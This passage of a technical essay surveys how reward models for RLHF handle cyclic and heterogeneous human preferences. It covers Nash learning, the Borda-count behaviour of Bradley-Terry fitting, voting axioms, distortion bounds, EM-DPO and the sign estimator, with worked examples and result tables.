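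Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on a set of cyclic preferences they assembled, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. This confirms that their model can represent cyclic preferences, but not that such preferences are common. They also report consistent gains over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. RewardBench mostly consists of comparisons between two responses, which can't form a cycle on their own, so those gains may come from the extra capacity of the network's output and not from modeling cycles.

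A model of cyclic preferences doesn't determine which response the policy should give, because a cycle has no best response. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to train the policy anyway. In one, from Azar and colleagues, the policy learns to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each response then has a single score again, its win rate against that opponent, but the score depends on which opponent is used.

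Munos and colleagues proposed the other answer, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2023. It treats training as a game between two policies, and looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest possible opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

Because a policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, the solution wins at least half the time on average against any policy. If one response beats every other, the solution always gives that response. In the example where two designs produced different rankings, the solution always gives A under both designs if the preference model has learned all three win rates correctly.

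In a cycle, the solution of the game mixes responses. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores A highest. A policy that maximises the score without a penalty therefore always answers A, and loses 60% of the time to a policy that always answers C. The solution answers C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. No policy beats it more than half the time.

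Training for this guarantee needs a preference model that is accurate on every pair of responses the two policies might produce, and it has to solve a game, whereas ordinary RLHF only has to maximize a score. By design, the same user may also get different answers to the same question. The objective counts only how often a response wins, so a response that beats each rival 51% of the time is a complete solution, even if another response is far more useful to the 49% who prefer it.

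### When one score is enough

The usual defence of scalar rewards is that cycles may be too rare or too weak to justify the drawbacks of a more general model. Part of this defence is statistical. Four responses to a prompt have six pairwise win rates, and six judgements are far too few to estimate each rate separately. A scalar model, which estimates only three score gaps, will be wrong if the preferences break the loop condition. But with so little data, a model that estimates all six win rates will usually be further off because of noise.

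The policy also doesn't need every pair to be ranked correctly. If one response beats all the others and the reward model puts it first, a cycle among the rest doesn't harm best-of-N sampling. But the reward model may not put it first. In the example with win rates of 55%, 90% and 60%, the model ranked B above A with even coverage of the pairs, although there was no cycle, and a policy that maximises the score would give B every time. Anyone who relies on a single score therefore has reason to compare the likely winners directly with each other, and not only with weak responses that both beat.

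A stronger cycle matters more but takes fewer judgements to detect. If each of three responses beats the next 55% of the time, a policy that settled on any one of them would lose to its strongest rival only 55% of the time, and raters would need about 400 judgements of the same three responses to detect the cycle. If each beats the next 90% of the time, any fixed choice would lose to one of the others 90% of the time, but a few dozen repeated judgements would usually be enough to reveal the cycle.

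## Pooling people who disagree

A 70% win rate for response A over response B can arise in different ways. Every rater may be unsure and pick A seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters may always pick A while the rest always pick B. If each rater judges the pair once, the outcome graph looks the same in both cases. Similarly, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters is equally consistent with each rater picking the better response 84% of the time and with 84% of raters always preferring one response while 16% always prefer the other.

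The difference matters for training because the labels that favour B are mostly noise if everyone is unsure, but come from people who would be worse off with A if everyone is sure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that some raters have no preference but the form forces them to choose. The table shows how often labels would conflict in three groups that each prefer A 70% of the time.

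| Raters | One rater, asked twice | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0% | 42% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% toss a coin | 30% | 42% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two columns is τ/2, where τ measures persistent disagreement as the variance across raters of each rater's average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. Researchers can therefore measure τ by asking the same raters twice, and can find the share of raters with no preference by adding a "no preference" button. They can't determine either from one anonymous label per rater. At a win rate of 70%, for example, the share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 60%, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 minus that share.

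The repeat test assumes that raters don't remember their first answer, because a rater who does will look more certain than they are. The guarantee for a single pair also requires thousands of judgements at the margins the team simulated. A developer could instead average the two conflict rates over many pairs, which would measure persistent disagreement across the dataset but not on any one question.

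### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

Suppose each rater follows Bradley-Terry, but with their own scores. If a share ω_h of raters has the scores u^(h), the pooled probability, as Fang and colleagues write it, is

P(i beats j) = Σ_h ω_h σ( u_i^(h) − u_j^(h) ).

This mixture is generally not a Bradley-Terry model, because pooling averages the raters' probabilities, while Bradley-Terry requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. For example, suppose half the raters have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent.

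| Pair | First half | Second half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| B over C | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| A over C | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of 1.60 for A over C, or a win rate of 83%. The pooled win rate for A over C cannot exceed 75%, however strongly the first half feels. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted win rates are 65% for A over B, 65% for B over C and 78% for A over C. The model ranks the three correctly, but it understates the win rates between neighbours and overstates the win rate for A over C.

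Other mixtures have no ranking that matches every majority preference. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, respectively. Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it violates the loop condition even though every rater is consistent. The cycle can persist when raters are uncertain. If each rater follows Bradley-Terry with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for their first, second and third choices, A still beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 59% of the time.

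With equal coverage, the fitted scores are all the same, so the ideal policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the three responses. Each group has a clear favourite, though, and a system that knew a user's group could give every user the response they prefer. If each group's choices are certain, the win rates also match those of one rater who judges by accuracy, brevity or tone at random, so a test for cycles can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's changing criteria.

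### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both cases as hidden context, meaning anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

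When every pair of responses is compared equally often, maximum likelihood already ranks them by total wins. A penalty on large scores doesn't change this ranking, because a response's expected wins and its penalty term both rise with its score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a penalty on large scores and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and raters rarely compare every pair equally often, so the Borda count describes the models' rankings only approximately.

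The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons with those that don't.

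This happens because the Borda count replaces a rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses. A response goes to the bottom whether it is slightly worse than the rest or catastrophic. The Borda order matches the order of average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. That is plausible for small random errors but not for the Pell Grant example, where raters disagree about one kind of content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone.

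The set of alternatives matters too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater.

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without C, B narrowly beats A in the pooled comparisons and has the higher average. Adding C, which is nobody's favourite, puts A first, because A beats C 86% of the time and B beats C only 63% of the time. In RLHF, a language model usually supplies the alternatives, so changing how it samples weak responses can change which strong response ranks first.

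Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by choosing C over B, even if they think B is better.

### An early remedy

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Training maximises the probability that a random draw from the preferred response's distribution exceeds a random draw from the other's. They tried a normal distribution and a categorical one, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

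They tested both on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher. The risk-averse versions score a response by the first percentile of its distribution.

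| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from risk aversion, since the distributions alone made the reward model slightly more vulnerable. The distributions helped to detect the conflict, though. In the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

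The experiment tested reward models but didn't train a policy. The method can't distinguish unsure raters from divided ones, since either can widen a distribution. It also draws the two responses' scores independently, although the same rater judges both. In the three-group cycle, each response is ranked first by one group, second by another and third by the last, so all three responses have the same true score distribution. Drawing scores independently would therefore give a predicted tie on every pair.

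Work from 2024 onwards focused more on the Borda result than on the remedy, and examined what is lost when a reward model follows a rule like Borda count.

### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that A rank above B if every rater prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the output be that ranking.

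Bradley-Terry fitting can violate majority consistency even with unrestricted scores and equal coverage. Suppose that of 100 consistent raters, 45 rank the responses A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, 10 rank them A, C, B and 5 rank them B, A, C. Then A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. These are the win rates from the earlier example, where the majorities gave the order A, B, C but the fitted model put B first. Pareto optimality still holds in this setting, because if every consistent rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response beats each third response at least as often as the other does.

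Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only the final layer of a reward model. This can happen with a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

An example based on their proof shows how a model can give no weight to a preference that every rater shares. A, B and C have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). For 70% of raters, the weights on the features are (1, 1), which gives the order A, B, C. For the other 30%, they are (−2, 1), which gives the reverse order. All raters like the second feature, but their disagreement over the first makes every pair split 70 to 30, and the fitted weights are 0.58 and 0.

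We now add a near-copy of each response, with 0.005 less of the first feature and 0.01 more of the second. Every rater prefers each near-copy to its original. Fitting all 15 pairs gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.04, which still rank each near-copy below its original. Correcting these three comparisons would hardly reduce the loss, because the two responses in each pair are so similar, and it would worsen the fit on the other twelve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same device in the original proof, a pair of candidates that differ by a vanishing amount.

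The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, and in this example the failure affects just tiny differences. When developers train the whole network, the features also change, which brings the model closer to the unrestricted case.

Ge and colleagues propose Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, a rule that satisfies both axioms. It favours responses that beat the most rivals by majority, and considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce. But it only orders the responses, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also needs meaningful gaps between their rewards. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continues this work in a metric setting, where voters and alternatives are points in a space and voters prefer the alternatives closer to them.

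### How much average utility is at stake

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a bad ranking loses, which axioms don't show. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the worst possible population. The paper assumes that each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the rater prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u_A − u_B)), where a larger k means more decisive raters.

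Suppose 81% of raters value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 19% value B at 1 and A at 0. With k = 5, A wins 50.5% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.081, while B's is 0.19. A method that picks A therefore achieves less than half the average utility of picking B. We can't detect this mistake from the win rate, because it would be the same if every rater very slightly preferred A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least

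(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This is 2.5 at k = 5 and 5.0 at k = 10. It approaches 1 as k approaches zero, because the logistic function is nearly linear over small gaps and the pooled win rates then track average utilities. As raters become more decisive, their choices carry less information about how much they care.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
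| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about k and a multiple of k² | At least exponential in k |

The limit on drift is a cap on the KL divergence from the starting model. Under this cap, RLHF's distortion has no bound, even for a fixed k, if the data collector can choose one response in a pair based on the other. The lower bound of about k/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each rater makes several comparisons, because neither method tracks which rater made which comparison.

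These results favour Nash learning only for its protection against the worst case. In the example with A and B, Nash learning also picks A. The proofs don't show how often real populations come close to the worst case for RLHF, which is an empirical question.

### Finding groups of raters

To avoid pooling raters who disagree, a developer might try to identify the groups they belong to. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one comparison per rater isn't enough to do this, even with infinitely many raters. Suppose half the raters score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Their choices on every pair split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

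Asking raters to choose the best of A, B and C distinguishes divided raters from indifferent ones. Under the Plackett-Luce model, divided raters choose A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%, whereas indifferent raters choose each a third of the time. B is every divided rater's second choice, which can't be inferred from pairwise data when a different person judges each pair.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics theorem. Choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of raters' weights if rewards are linear in known features, those features vary enough, the weights don't have too many extreme values, and a rater's type isn't linked to the responses they see. InstructGPT's rankings contain this kind of information, but the pairwise loss doesn't use it.

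Many varied comparisons from each rater also work, but each rater has to make at least as many comparisons as the reward has features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the comparison format as a form of "ballot design" because the format determines what anyone can later learn about the raters.

EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, then trains one policy per group with the raters weighted by these probabilities. Suppose there are two equally large groups and a rater makes five choices. The first group's model gives each choice a probability of 70%, and the second group's model gives each 40%. The probability that the rater belongs to the first group is then 94%, compared with 64% after a single choice.

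They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per rater. The figures are accuracies for each personality's best-matching policy.

| Training | First | Its opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| DPO with known groups | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses improved results for the opposed personalities, but most of the gap to results with known groups remained. A three-way choice carries more information than a pairwise choice, so identification may not explain the whole gain. On simulated raters from four countries, with 32 questions each, EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and less accurate for the other two.

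A developer who knows the groups but can't tell which one a user belongs to still needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the groups' policies to minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own ideal policy. The largest regret fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 with this method on the country data, but only from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

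### The case for one pooled score

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy should follow the average reward across types, which requires extra information about the raters. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep the anonymous pairs but change the loss, choosing scores that agree with as many labels as possible instead of scores that make the labels most probable.

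The method relies on symmetric disagreement. Let t be the gap between the average utilities of two responses, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be a rater's deviations from those averages. The pooled win rate is the average of σ(t + ε₁ − ε₂) over raters, which increases with t. If ε₁ − ε₂ is as likely to take any value as its negative, the win rate is 50% at t = 0. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility, so a ranking that matches the majority preferences orders responses by average utility.

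Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each response separately, but their proof requires it to hold for all responses jointly. Every rater must have an equally common mirror image, whose scores differ from the average by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The three-group cycle meets only the separate condition. Each response scores 2, 0 and −2 across the groups, which is symmetric around an average of zero, yet A beats B 59% of the time.

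When rewards are linear and the differences between responses' features are normally distributed, ordinary fitting produces weights that point in the direction of the average of c(θ)θ. Here θ is a rater's vector of weights, and c(θ) is the average of p(1 − p) over that rater's choices, where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response to the second. Confident raters have a small c because their p is usually near 0 or 1, so they count for less than they would in a plain average of θ.

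A very confident rater's influence, c(θ)θ, is capped, much as it is in an ordinary vote. With one feature and a standard normal difference, it is 0.21 when θ is 1, 0.39 when θ is 10, and never more than 0.40. Aouad and colleagues say that the most confident raters are ignored in the limit, but that would require c(θ)θ to fall to zero, and it levels off instead.

In simulations with language models imitating real people, the new loss reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. These raters didn't have to satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method may tolerate some violations. But it doesn't help a minority with strong preferences. In the example with 81% and 19% of raters, it also picks A, because A wins most comparisons.

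Whether that is a mistake depends on what the utilities mean. In a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters, the scale of a person's scores reflects how consistently they choose, not how much they care. Someone who always prefers British spelling appears to care as much as someone who always rejects dangerous medical advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could itself be dangerous. A rule that limits each person's influence loses information about intensity, which comparisons don't measure directly.
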